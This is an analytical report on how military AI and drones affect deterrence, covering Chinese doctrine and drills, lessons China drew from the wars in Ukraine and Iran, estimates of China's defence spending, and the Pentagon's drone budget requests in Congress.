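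Seven teams are too few for precise estimates, but all three teams in the crewed group chose to bomb and none of the other four did. If those three had been going to bomb whatever the aircraft was, the chance of random assignment putting them all in the crewed group was only 1 in 35. The result is discouraging for a government that wants to show resolve with drones. A few soldiers stationed near a border can deter an attack because killing them would probably bring their country into the war, but a few drones there would be a much weaker deterrent.

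*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report on a wargame by the American research organisation RAND, reached a similar but more hesitant conclusion. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in East Asia and all sides had autonomous weapons. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, describes the moves. During exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched. Later, China followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, but the American players could not see the point of the move.

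In the game, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". China responded with a mass missile attack on the allied fleets. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better, but also that replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. This was one exploratory game without a comparison group, so it shows how a crisis could go wrong but not how often that would happen.

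Sechser, on the other side of the argument, points out that a threat should be easy to believe if carrying it out costs little. Sterbenz and Trager (2019) argue in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that this is true only against weak opponents. In their model, a state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of war. Suppose a strong state has a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 20, an expected gain of 18. If war with soldiers would cost it 25, its threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 5, it is willing to fight, and the weaker state has good reason to believe the threat.

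If the opponent is equally strong, the chance of winning falls to 50% and the expected gain to 10, while losses from war would be 60 because the enemy can bomb cities and bases. Autonomous weapons might reduce those losses by 10 by sparing soldiers, but the remaining 50 would still far exceed the gain. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect states facing a strong rival to keep using costly signals, including deliberately placing troops in harm's way.

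Zegart's survey of foreign officers supports the more favourable view of drones. However, the Freeman Spogli Institute notes that she studied next-generation drones, essentially uncrewed fighter jets, not quadcopters or the Reapers and Predators already in service. Her results may not apply to a $35,000 copy of a Shahed.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention. It also suggests, based on a model, that new technology makes an American commitment more credible by improving the chance of winning or making mobilisation cheaper, rather than by making the fighting cheaper.

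A leader can also make a threat harder to back out of by letting a machine decide whether to attack. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this with nuclear threats, in preregistered experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. Some respondents read a vague warning, some an explicit nuclear threat, and others an explicit threat that an automated launch system would carry out. Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones. Automation made threats somewhat more credible or effective in each of the three studies, though not consistently.

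Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether the effect carries over to conventional weapons, and in RAND's game the Chinese players gave little weight to the ships' autonomous setting. By assuring people that humans make the final decisions, Admiral Cooper gives up any advantage of having a machine that can't be dissuaded from attacking. That is sensible, since the attack could be a mistake.

### Errors as signals

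A visible mistake is more believable than a press release because few governments would embarrass themselves on purpose. A mistake can end a tripwire bluff by showing that a weapon is less reliable than its owner claimed. It can also show how much harm to civilians a government will accept for speed, which an adversary may see as ruthlessness or as a political weakness to exploit.

A rival will find it hard to judge how much one mistake proves. It might think a targeting system is equally likely to be wrong 5% or 25% of the time. If it inspected one strike at random and found an error, it should raise the probability of the 25% rate from 50% to 25 ÷ (25 + 5), or about 83%. But journalists and investigators look for the worst strikes, not random ones. In a campaign of 13,000 targets, even a system with the 5% rate would make about 650 errors, so the rival should expect a notorious case at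 either rate.

The cause of a failure is also hard to identify from outside. In the strike on the school in Minab, the reported evidence points mainly to old data and missing checks. A rival that blamed the software instead might spend money on fooling image recognition, when moving its headquarters more often would help more. Kunertova adds that complex AI systems will have accidents that are hard to distinguish from enemy interference. A state whose system fails in a crisis may therefore suspect a cyberattack that never happened.

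### Too much response, or too little?

The same doubt about a rival's software can produce too much spending and too little caution. The attacker in the earlier example attacks if the chance of winning is above 0.5. Suppose that chance is 0.6 if the defender's AI is hype and 0.4 if it works as advertised, and the attacker thinks there is a 30% chance it works. The overall chance of winning is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so the attacker attacks. Now suppose a countermeasure costs 10 and would prevent losses of 100 if the AI works. The expected saving is 30, so the attacker also buys the countermeasure. Buying it makes sense if the attacker thinks there is at least a 10% chance the AI works, but the attacker is deterred only if that chance is at least 50%.

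The purchase is prudent, even though it will prove unnecessary seven times in ten. Kunertova's report describes a scenario in which hype drives strategy and countries race for "phantom AI advantages". The experiments are consistent with this. Members of the British public who read the automated nuclear threat were more supportive of military spending than those who read the vague one, though some of that effect may have come from the explicit wording rather than the automation.

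Fear of falling behind may also sway the officers who advise on such purchases. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, surveyed officers at two American war colleges, randomly varying what the AI did and who oversaw it. Compared with a baseline group, trust fell by 18.8% when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight and by 10.5% under human oversight. Yet officers supported AI for battlefield decisions under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Those who believed other countries' adoption forced the United States to follow tended to trust the technology more. The sample was not representative of the American military, and Chinese or Russian officers may think differently.

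Some rivals will respond too little, as Austria did when it saw the Prussian needle-gun and kept its old rifles. With AI, a rival is more likely to invest in the wrong part of the system. Drones are easier to film, count and buy than clean data, trained analysts and the habit of checking targets, so a rival can overspend on drones and neglect what made the strikes fast or accurate. Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, regards drones and AI targeting as an evolution rather than a revolution, and warns the Pentagon to balance the high-tech arms race against the readiness of its existing forces.

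## How has China changed its doctrine, training and spending?

In autumn 2017, more than four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Xi Jinping told a Communist Party congress that China should speed up development of an "intelligent" military. The phrase "intelligent warfare" had begun to appear in Chinese academic papers and newspapers around that time, according to NIDS, a Japanese defence ministry research institute. The PLA's term, now usually translated as "intelligentized warfare", means war shaped by AI, from intelligence and command to weapons and supply. In Chinese doctrine it follows "informatized" warfare, the networked fighting that Jiang Zemin told the PLA to prepare for in 2004.

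China's 2019 defence white paper mentioned intelligent warfare, and NIDS took this to mean that the PLA had reached some consensus on preparing for it. Xi made it a major priority in 2020, and that year's edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard PLA text on doctrine, called it a "new military revolution". CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles published between October 2017 and December 2020, whose writers already imagined a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. But NIDS could not tell how the PLA thought such a war would differ from an informatized one. The wars in Ukraine and Iran could therefore still influence how the PLA applied an idea it had already adopted.

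China had also begun work on the weapons. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, cites a 2009 patent application for drone-swarm technology with links to the PLA. By 2021 the PLA had identified swarms as a field where it might overtake the United States, whose drones were better overall. It had also invested in large fixed-wing drones such as the Wing Loong-2, which resemble the American MQ-9 Reaper, and its writers often cited American operations as examples of effective drone warfare. Earlier American combat demonstrations had probably shaped these plans, so the baseline already included some response to a rival.

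### From a Ukrainian tactic to a Chinese drill

*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) measures how quickly China responds to new tactics in Ukraine. Lilly Min-Chen Lee is affiliated with a Taiwanese institute that studies democracy and emerging technology, and Kateryna Bondar works at CSIS, which published the study on 7 October. They analysed more than 90 Chinese-language texts that 45 outlets published between July 2022 and August 2026. The outlets ranged from the newspaper of the Central Military Commission to journals of the corporations that build China's missiles, ships and aircraft.

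Researchers traced five innovations: attacks by uncrewed boats, fibre-optic FPV drones, FPV interceptors, raids like Operation Spider's Web, and separate units for uncrewed systems. For each, they looked for the first use in combat, the first Chinese analysis, and the first public sign of matching PLA training or equipment. Chinese analysts usually described a new tactic within four months. The lesson generally took a year or more to reach training, equipment or organisation, Gabriel Dominguez reported in the South China Morning Post.

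Chinese analysts called the war in Ukraine a "living textbook" and 2024 the first year of global drone warfare. They studied tactics, the economics of mass production, ways to shorten the time between finding and hitting a target, and how to organise drone units. Many wrote from the point of view of the side under attack. Designers of air and harbour defences saw Ukraine's strikes on Russian ships, ports and airfields as a preview of what an enemy might do to China. Lee and Bondar found that China built defensive lessons into new equipment faster than other lessons. Chinese engineers started on countermeasures even though Ukraine was not trying to frighten China.

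The PLA adapted its training fastest in response to Spider's Web, the raid on Russia's bomber bases. About four and a half months after the raid, a PLA brigade practised repelling a drone attack in a drill involving more than 20 drone operators. The navy took much longer to practise against uncrewed boats. It held its first such drill, in which the boats chased missile craft, in August 2025, 35 months after a Ukrainian sea drone washed ashore near the Russian-held port of Sevastopol. In April 2026 a group of frigates from the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, fired live ammunition at uncrewed boats.

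The navy may have taken longer partly because it needs target boats, warships and a cleared stretch of sea for an exercise, whereas a brigade can stage a drone raid with small drones and a few dozen people. The starting points also differ. Spider's Web was a spectacular success from its first day, but Lee and Bondar started the navy's count from a drone boat lying on a beach, which had not yet sunk anything. The navy's delay would look shorter if they had counted from the first successful attack by such a boat.

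Chinese state television, CCTV, did not mention Ukraine in its reports on the brigade's drill, so the connection with Spider's Web is Lee and Bondar's inference. Its strength depends on how often the PLA would have held such a drill anyway. If CCTV normally showed one about twice a year, at irregular intervals, the chance of seeing at least one in any period of four and a half months would be about 53%, and the timing would be very weak evidence. If it normally showed one once in five years, the chance would be only about 7%, and a drill so soon after the raid would be hard to explain as coincidence.

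Drills against drones are not rare. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) describes several PLA brigades trying out countermeasures. The drill's content is better evidence than the fact that it took place, because Militarnyi reports that it dealt with infiltration similar to the Ukrainian raid. Observers in Chan, *How is China's military learning from the Ukraine war?*, had earlier made a similar inference, interpreting CCTV footage of a Hebei brigade using drones and radars against an opponent with missiles as a sign of lessons from Ukraine.

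Other changes are easier to document, but their cause is just as unclear. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, has trained with FPV drones. Chinese arms makers have exhibited lasers, microwave weapons and combined missile-and-gun systems for shooting drones down. China has set up several universities and courses on uncrewed systems, and on 30 September 2026 the PLA's Army Engineering University opened a faculty of uncrewed and intelligent engineering. A new faculty suggests a longer commitment than a single drill, but the PLA had been planning for intelligentized warfare since 2017 and would probably have wanted one eventually anyway.

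A year's delay is long by the standards of the war in Ukraine, where Russia replaced one antenna design on its Geran drones after about three months. If the PLA took a year to copy a jammer, it would be training with obsolete equipment. But a Chinese brigade guarding an airfield mainly needs to know that an enemy may launch drones from a truck outside the fence, and that lesson will stay useful longer than the details of any one antenna.

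### Cheap drones or clever ones?

The PLA had committed to swarms and to large, sophisticated drones rather than the cheap FPVs that dominate the front in Ukraine. ISW thinks it is now learning selectively from foreign wars, interpreting them in a way that supports that choice.

On 12 March 2026 the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published several commentaries on foreign drone forces. One praised Russia's Rubikon centre for its battlefield successes and for linking front-line units with developers, but did not mention its use of cheap drones. Another commentator wrote that uncrewed warfare does not necessarily cost less, citing expensive American drones. On 25 March an article in the paper concluded that AI-driven swarms would be the next stage of drone warfare, because software could overcome the jamming that hampers drones in Ukraine.

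On the same day, CCTV showed a Chinese system called Atlas. It reported that one launcher carries 48 drones and one command vehicle or post can coordinate 96. Chinese sources say the Jiutian, a large drone that carries smaller ones, can coordinate 100. These figures are state media claims, not evidence of what the systems can do. The PLA has not used either system in a war.

ISW also counts the conversion of more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones as a sign that the PLA still favours swarms, but it is at least as much a sign that the PLA favours mass attacks without coordination between drones. An old jet on an automatic flight control system is expendable, and 200 of them launched together would be a swarm only if they also coordinated in flight. China may have been doing roughly what Russia does with its Geran drones, using airframes it already owned.

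An invasion of Taiwan would also differ from the war in Ukraine. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, too far for the small quadcopters that attack soldiers in Ukraine, so the PLA would need drones that could cross it or take off from ships. It has been testing large drones that can fly from its amphibious assault ships, and in November 2025 it began sea trials of the *Sichuan*, an assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult that Chinese sources call a drone carrier. ISW expects China to send swarms first, to exhaust air defences in Taiwan or at American bases before its missiles arrive. The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* describes simulated invasions in which the PLA relied heavily on drones, ending with precision airdrops to support the landing. PLA planners might therefore reasonably want bigger and more autonomous drones than the Ukrainians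 have.

ISW accepts that the PLA's approach may prove better, and that its report is not a full review of Chinese writing. It also gives a way to test its argument. If the PLA came to favour cheap drones, it would buy them in numbers closer to Ukraine's, train many FPV pilots and probably add FPV companies to its ordinary brigades. Analysts could look for all of these changes in public reports.

Cheap drones also require junior officers to act without waiting for permission. In November 2026, writers in *PLA Daily* cited Ukraine's Delta system and argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts doubted that the party would let officers decide for themselves. Brigades experimenting with counter-drone measures have some freedom, but analysts quoted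 in *The Star* warned that the brigades were duplicating one another's work, which could slow progress.

### Chinese readings of the war with Iran

Chinese writers treated the American campaign as proof that military AI works. Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that a commentator in *PLA Daily* urged the PLA in April 2026 to integrate AI faster. The commentator called the war the first in which a military had used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning attacks and assessing the results, and said this had "practically demonstrated and validated" the technology's potential. The commentator wanted the PLA to concentrate on situational awareness, including software that tracks an enemy and predicts its intentions.

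The commentary is direct evidence that the American display strengthened a Chinese argument for investment, but weaker evidence that the display changed anyone's mind, because *PLA Daily* had been promoting intelligentized warfare for years.

Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*, published in August, covers much more Chinese writing. In it, Tye Graham, a researcher at BluePath Labs and retired US Army officer, found that PLA scholars thought the war had confirmed existing plans. Two academics at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, described a shift from a clash of forces to a "systems competition", in which each side attacks the networks that connect the other's sensors, commanders and weapons. A colleague of theirs wrote that the war had sped up the move to AI-enabled "kill webs", in which many sensors can pass targets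 to many weapons, so an attack can continue after the enemy destroys part of the network.

Before the war began in February 2026, researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had already outlined software that would combine drone video, intercepted signals and satellite images to plan strikes, much as Maven does. The idea was therefore not copied from the war. At most, they could have learned from the war that such a system could work under fire.

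The researchers considered the parts of the system that are hard to film, such as data and rehearsal, and did not assume that software alone won the war. Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Science argued that American AI was fast because it could draw on years of human intelligence, electronic surveillance and records of people's routines, and because the attackers had rehearsed. Kuang also warned that a powerful algorithm is of little use if its data are unreliable or out of date. Other PLA theorists added that an enemy can feed an algorithm deceptive data.

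Chinese analysts also wrote a good deal about the limits of American power. Several discussed how cheap Iranian drones and missiles used up Patriot interceptors that cost far more. Scholars at a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, drew attention to ammunition stocks, industrial capacity and the vulnerability of America's forward bases. Writers at China's National Defense University also named ports, pipelines, power stations and data centres as worthwhile targets. Another report from a ministry-linked think tank argued that military AI makes data centres physical targets, since targeting software depends on them.

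PLA analysts may have found their plans confirmed because the plans were good, or because they saw what they expected to see, as Jervis would have predicted. They also have a professional reason to agree with established policy, particularly during a purge. ISW says officers who deviate from it risk prosecution for disloyalty. Graham concludes that the publications do not prove the PLA has turned lessons from Iran into doctrine, organisation or purchases.

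### Is there any sign of deterrence?

The campaign opened with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a display of fast, precise targeting as likely as any to make foreign leaders more cautious. But none of the Chinese writers whom Liu and Graham discuss argues that Beijing should postpone a move against Taiwan, lower its aims or avoid a confrontation with Washington. When they describe American strengths, they conclude that China should develop its own or find a way around them. For example, they want backup command posts so that units can keep fighting after losing contact with headquarters.

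We can infer little from this silence about what Chinese leaders believe. A military newspaper is very unlikely to report that the United States had frightened the PLA, so the published record would look much the same whether or not Xi had become more cautious. A postponed exercise, a leaked assessment or a change in orders to the forces facing Taiwan would be better evidence, but the published commentaries contain no evidence of these.

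The war may also have made Chinese planners more confident. They may have lowered their estimate of China's chances after seeing the speed of American targeting, then raised it after seeing cheap drones use up interceptors meant partly for the Pacific. Nobody outside Beijing knows which effect was larger. Tang Zhichao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences expected the war to increase interest in missiles, drones and weapons for keeping an enemy's forces out of a region. China would use the same weapons to keep American ships away from Taiwan.

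### The official budget hardly moved

China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, or about $277 billion. This is a 7% increase, after 7.2% in each of the previous three years, according to Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026). The average annual increase from 2015 to 2025 was also 7%, according to the Lowy Institute's *Solving puzzle China's defence spending*. Official budget growth did not jump after the invasion of Ukraine, the fighting in Gaza or Spider's Web.

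The budget can't reflect the war with Iran. Beijing had announced it by 5 March, less than a week after the first strikes, and officials must have settled the figure earlier. The 2027 budget is the first annual budget that could reflect the war.

China's military budget is growing slightly more slowly than before, but still faster than the government's target for economic growth, which Beijing recently lowered to 4.5%. This shows that the military remains a priority in leaner times. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, compared the increase with that target and wrote that China was "effectively accelerating" its military spending, but the budget would have been 3 to 4 billion yuan (about half a billion dollars) larger if Beijing had kept the rate of increase at 7.2%.

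The PLA could have moved a lot of money from tanks to drones without changing the official spending total. China's defence white papers have varied in detail over the years, according to CSIS, and the latest, from July 2019, divides spending into only three categories: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Neither AI nor drones has its own category, so most public evidence about them comes from exhibitions, television footage and individual purchases.

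The official figure also omits some spending. In 2025 the Pentagon judged that the real total might be 32% to 63% higher. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) warns that many outside estimates are greatly inflated, partly because of how they convert yuan into dollars. Suppose China pays a soldier $20,000 a year at the exchange rate, while America pays a comparable soldier $60,000. An analyst comparing the size of the two armies could reasonably count the Chinese soldier as $60,000. But tripling the price of a Chinese missile would be a mistake if its parts cost nearly as much in China as in America. The article therefore uses separate conversion rates for personnel, operations and equipment.

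| Measure | Year | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2026 | 277 |
| Official budget plus the Pentagon's 32–63% | 2026 | 366–452 |
| Lowy Institute projection, adjusted for Chinese prices | 2026 | 543 |
| Long Term Strategy Group estimate, equipment only | 2024 | 158 |

Starting from the 2024 estimate in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, the Lowy Institute projected that China's spending would reach almost $1 trillion in 2035 if it kept growing by 7% a year. Because the projection assumes that the earlier growth rate continues, it can't be evidence that foreign wars have changed that rate.

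### The equipment estimate

The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimates that China spent about $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, some $6 billion more than the Pentagon (The Jerusalem Post, *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*). CBS News reported the estimate on 4 December 2026 (*China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026). The consultancy dates China's lead to 2022, when it was about $3 billion (ChinaTechNews, *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year*, 2026). The United States still spends far more on defence overall, but more of its money goes on maintaining existing forces.

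A lead of $6 billion is less than 4% of $158 billion, so a small error in the estimate could erase it. The Pentagon's range for China's total spending is far wider than that lead. The $158 billion would also be about two-thirds of China's official 2024 budget, which was worth about $240 billion at the 2026 exchange rate and also had to cover soldiers' pay, food and training. The estimate therefore implies either a great deal of spending beyond the ordinary equipment budget or a generous conversion into dollars.

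Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about AI, because it also covers ships, missiles and aircraft, many of which China orders years before delivery. China's lead began in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, too early for lessons from that war to affect deliveries much. The consultancy wrote that American spending slowed while the PLA's accelerated, so part of the change came from American decisions. The figures stop in 2024, before Spider's Web and the war with Iran.

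### Targeting networks and the people who would use them

American officials see faster change in the PLA's networks than the budget suggests. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in early December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, said China was building its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. Rounds said the United States had known this was coming, but in the past year it had happened "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*).

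Rounds has access to secret intelligence, so the statement deserves some weight. But Rounds gave no figures, and was speaking at a conference where officials and contractors make the case for defence spending. Another speaker, Horacio Rozanski, stressed how useful advanced Nvidia chips would be in targeting networks. Rozanski heads Booz Allen, which sells AI services to the US government.

China had reasons to build such a network besides the war with Iran, although the timing would fit a reaction to it. Missiles meant to hit American aircraft carriers hundreds or thousands of kilometres out at sea need constant updates on where the ships are, a requirement that Trevithick notes analysts have discussed for years. A network that made rapid progress during 2026 must have been under construction well before the first American strike on Iran.

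Senator Rounds credited nuclear weapons, not AI, with keeping the peace with China for decades. He thinks AI-enabled targeting brings the two countries closer to a point where war could start much more quickly. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said at the same event that the "brazenness" of a recent Chinese test of an apparent space-based missile interceptor had surprised him. Jensen and colleagues had predicted that an American success might push China to display something new, but the interceptor test is a doubtful example because the public learned of it from a Reuters report rather than from an announcement in Beijing.

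A month earlier, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) had questioned in the CSIS report *Peace Disease* whether the PLA could make full use of its new equipment. They interviewed military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with Chinese forces. They think the PLA could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting. This means finding, attacking and assessing targets that are not in the original plan, and it is the task where a kill web should be most useful.

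Rounds and the CSIS researchers could both be right, because a military can have a fast network and still make decisions slowly. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, and the two may disagree during a battle. Suppose software finds a missile launcher in ten minutes, but approval to strike it takes four hours. If the launcher drives off after three hours, the software has made no difference. Jones and colleagues also doubt that the army, navy, air force and missile force would work together well, although China created joint commands a decade ago.

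Corruption makes it hard even for Beijing to know what its forces can do. The CSIS report lists falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and defective weapons among the possible effects. Purges meant partly to deal with such problems have removed experienced officers. ISW counts more than 100 senior officials expelled since 2022, about 60% of whom had operational rather than political careers. The Central Military Commission has shrunk from seven members to two, including Xi. The PLA last fought a major war almost 50 years ago, against Vietnam, and performed relatively poorly. CSIS found that its training still lacks the "smell of gunpowder", a phrase quoted in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026).

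If Xi shares these doubts, they could be restraining China more than anything the United States did in Iran. Outside observers might then credit American AI for China's restraint toward Taiwan when the main reason was the state of China's officer corps.

Specialists disagree about how serious the PLA's weaknesses are. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) describes views ranging from those who think the PLA can't overcome its organisational problems to those who believe it could already take Taiwan even if the United States intervened. It considers the most alarmist arguments poorly grounded in knowledge of the PLA. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, warns against underestimating the PLA. China has spent years modifying civilian ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, developing equipment to land troops without a port, and strengthening dozens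 of air bases against attack. It has also rapidly expanded its missile forces. Most of this work is preparation for a war over Taiwan, which the PLA has been preparing for since its 1993 strategy, and little of it depends on how AI performed in Ukraine or Iran.

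## How have the United States, Europe and Taiwan changed their spending?

The Pentagon publishes far more detail about its drone budgets than Beijing does, but its figures are nearly as easy to misread. In April 2026, two weeks after the ceasefire with Iran, it asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had received for that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the request also covered work that other offices had paid for in earlier years. By early December, Congress had approved none of the request.

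### From Replicator to the DAWG

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced an initiative called Replicator in August 2023. It was to give American forces thousands of "attritable" drones, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025, according to Task & Purpose. (American fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.)

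By the end of its two-year schedule in August 2025, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones rather than thousands. Some models were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build. Officials struggled to find software that could control drones from different makers together. The DAWG, set up in 2025, then absorbed the initiative.

That summer the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section in a budget request for the first time. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* breaks down the $13.4 billion requested for fiscal 2026. Aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion, surface vessels for $1.7 billion, underwater craft for $734 million, ground vehicles for $210 million, and the software that connects them for $1.2 billion. The Pentagon requested another $3.1 billion for defences against drones. Little of this resembled the cheap drones used in Ukraine.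 The Navy's share, for example, included three MQ-25s, large carrier-based jet drones that refuel other aircraft.

The 2027 request was much larger. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, asked for $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", the last of which means supplying forces under attack. He also asked for $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described the DAWG as a little-known office that works with American commandos, and said its increase appeared to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

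### Four times as much, or twice?

A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all uncrewed efforts, from buying drones to training and maintenance. The 2026 autonomy line is therefore a better baseline than the DAWG's own 2026 budget. The request is about four times as large as that line.

The two figures still do not cover the same things. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that the $53.6 billion would go to uncrewed systems ($16.9 billion), counter-drone equipment ($14.4 billion), contested logistics ($13.5 billion), collaborative autonomy ($4.5 billion), and institutions and personnel ($4.3 billion). The 2026 autonomy line did not include counter-drone work, and its published breakdown has no entry for logistics. Without those two items, the 2027 figure falls to $25.7 billion,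 a little under twice the 2026 line.

| 2027 request | 2026 figure | Ratio | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG, $54.6 billion | DAWG's own budget, $0.226 billion | 242 | In 2026 other offices paid for most drones |
| DAWG's main request, $53.6 billion | Autonomy line, $13.4 billion | 4.0 | The 2027 figure includes counter-drone work and logistics |
| The same without those two items, $25.7 billion | Autonomy line, $13.4 billion | 1.9 | Other categories may also differ |
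| All drone and counter-drone requests, $74.6 billion | Autonomy and counter-drone lines, $16.5 billion | 4.5 | The 2027 figure includes logistics and some munitions |

The DAWG would also have up to five years to spend its money. Spread evenly over five years, the $53.6 billion would come to $10.7 billion a year, less than the Pentagon requested for autonomy in 2026. The Pentagon can also spread ordinary procurement money over several years, though not usually five. The official said the DAWG could spend its money in two years if necessary.

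The breakdowns also give a rough idea of how much of the money is for AI. Collaborative autonomy, the closest item to true swarming, makes up 8% of the $53.6 billion, and the connecting software made up 9% of the 2026 autonomy line. Some drones carry recognition software that the Pentagon counts as part of the drone, so AI's true share may be higher. Still, in the published figures, the Pentagon requests many more drones and drone defences without giving software a larger share.

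### What Congress had approved

The White House put only $1 billion of the DAWG request in the ordinary defence budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion, or 98%, depended on a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, so Republicans could have passed this one without Democratic votes. Hurst said the Pentagon had used reconciliation for one-time increases and fast-changing technology, partly because it gave more freedom over when to spend the money.

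Republican support was weak from the start, and in June two of the party's senior senators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, said they did not expect the bill to pass. House Republicans then proposed a much smaller package with $60 billion for defence, slightly less than the administration wanted for the costs of the Iran war alone (Defense Daily's *House Republicans’ Blueprint For Reconciliation 3.0 Includes $60 Billion For Defense*). By August, three of the four congressional defence committees had released bills, and none included the reconciliation money. McDougal (2026), *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, puts the DAWG at the top of its list of what the Pentagon would lose.

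In October Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous weapons. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but Breaking Defense reported in April that the $53.6 billion was itself reconciliation money. Hegseth was therefore probably asking for the same money again, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

Democrats won the House in the November midterm elections, leaving Republicans only a few weeks before they lost control in January. President Trump called on Republicans to pass the $350 billion defence package immediately (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*), but many did not want to spend their final days in power adding to the national debt (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the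 bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). Rogers thought any smaller version would have to replace the money that operations in Venezuela and Iran had taken from the defence budget.

The ordinary spending bills contain far less for the DAWG. The House committee's version includes the $1 billion in the base request for the group and $1.4 billion for a counter-drone task force, according to Traders Union's *House Appropriations Committee releases FY27 defense spending bill*. The Senate committee's version has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If the $3 billion is on top of the base request, the group would have about $4 billion, almost 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7% of what the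 Pentagon wanted.

Neither version had become law by 3 December. Government funding was due to expire on 11 December, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was preparing to combine a stopgap funding bill with the annual defence policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). A stopgap generally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels, which for the DAWG would be about $19 million a month unless Congress made an exception. Senator Rounds expected the stopgap to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

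The policy bill may change the American military even without the money. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would create a combatant command for autonomous systems (Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026)). Combatant commands are the Pentagon's highest operational headquarters, like the one Admiral Cooper runs for the Middle East.

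A foreign government such as China's would overestimate American drone forces if it treated the April request as money already spent. It would underestimate them if it looked only at the DAWG's budget under a stopgap, because the Army, Navy and Air Force also buy their own drones.

### Ukraine, Iran or China?

American officials have changed the examples they use to justify drones. Hicks's main reason for Replicator was China. When the Pentagon presented the 2026 budget request, a Navy official said two carrier groups in the Middle East were "engaged in combat every day" against enemy drones. In April 2026 Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 request, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. He told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed to use this approach "to protect our force".

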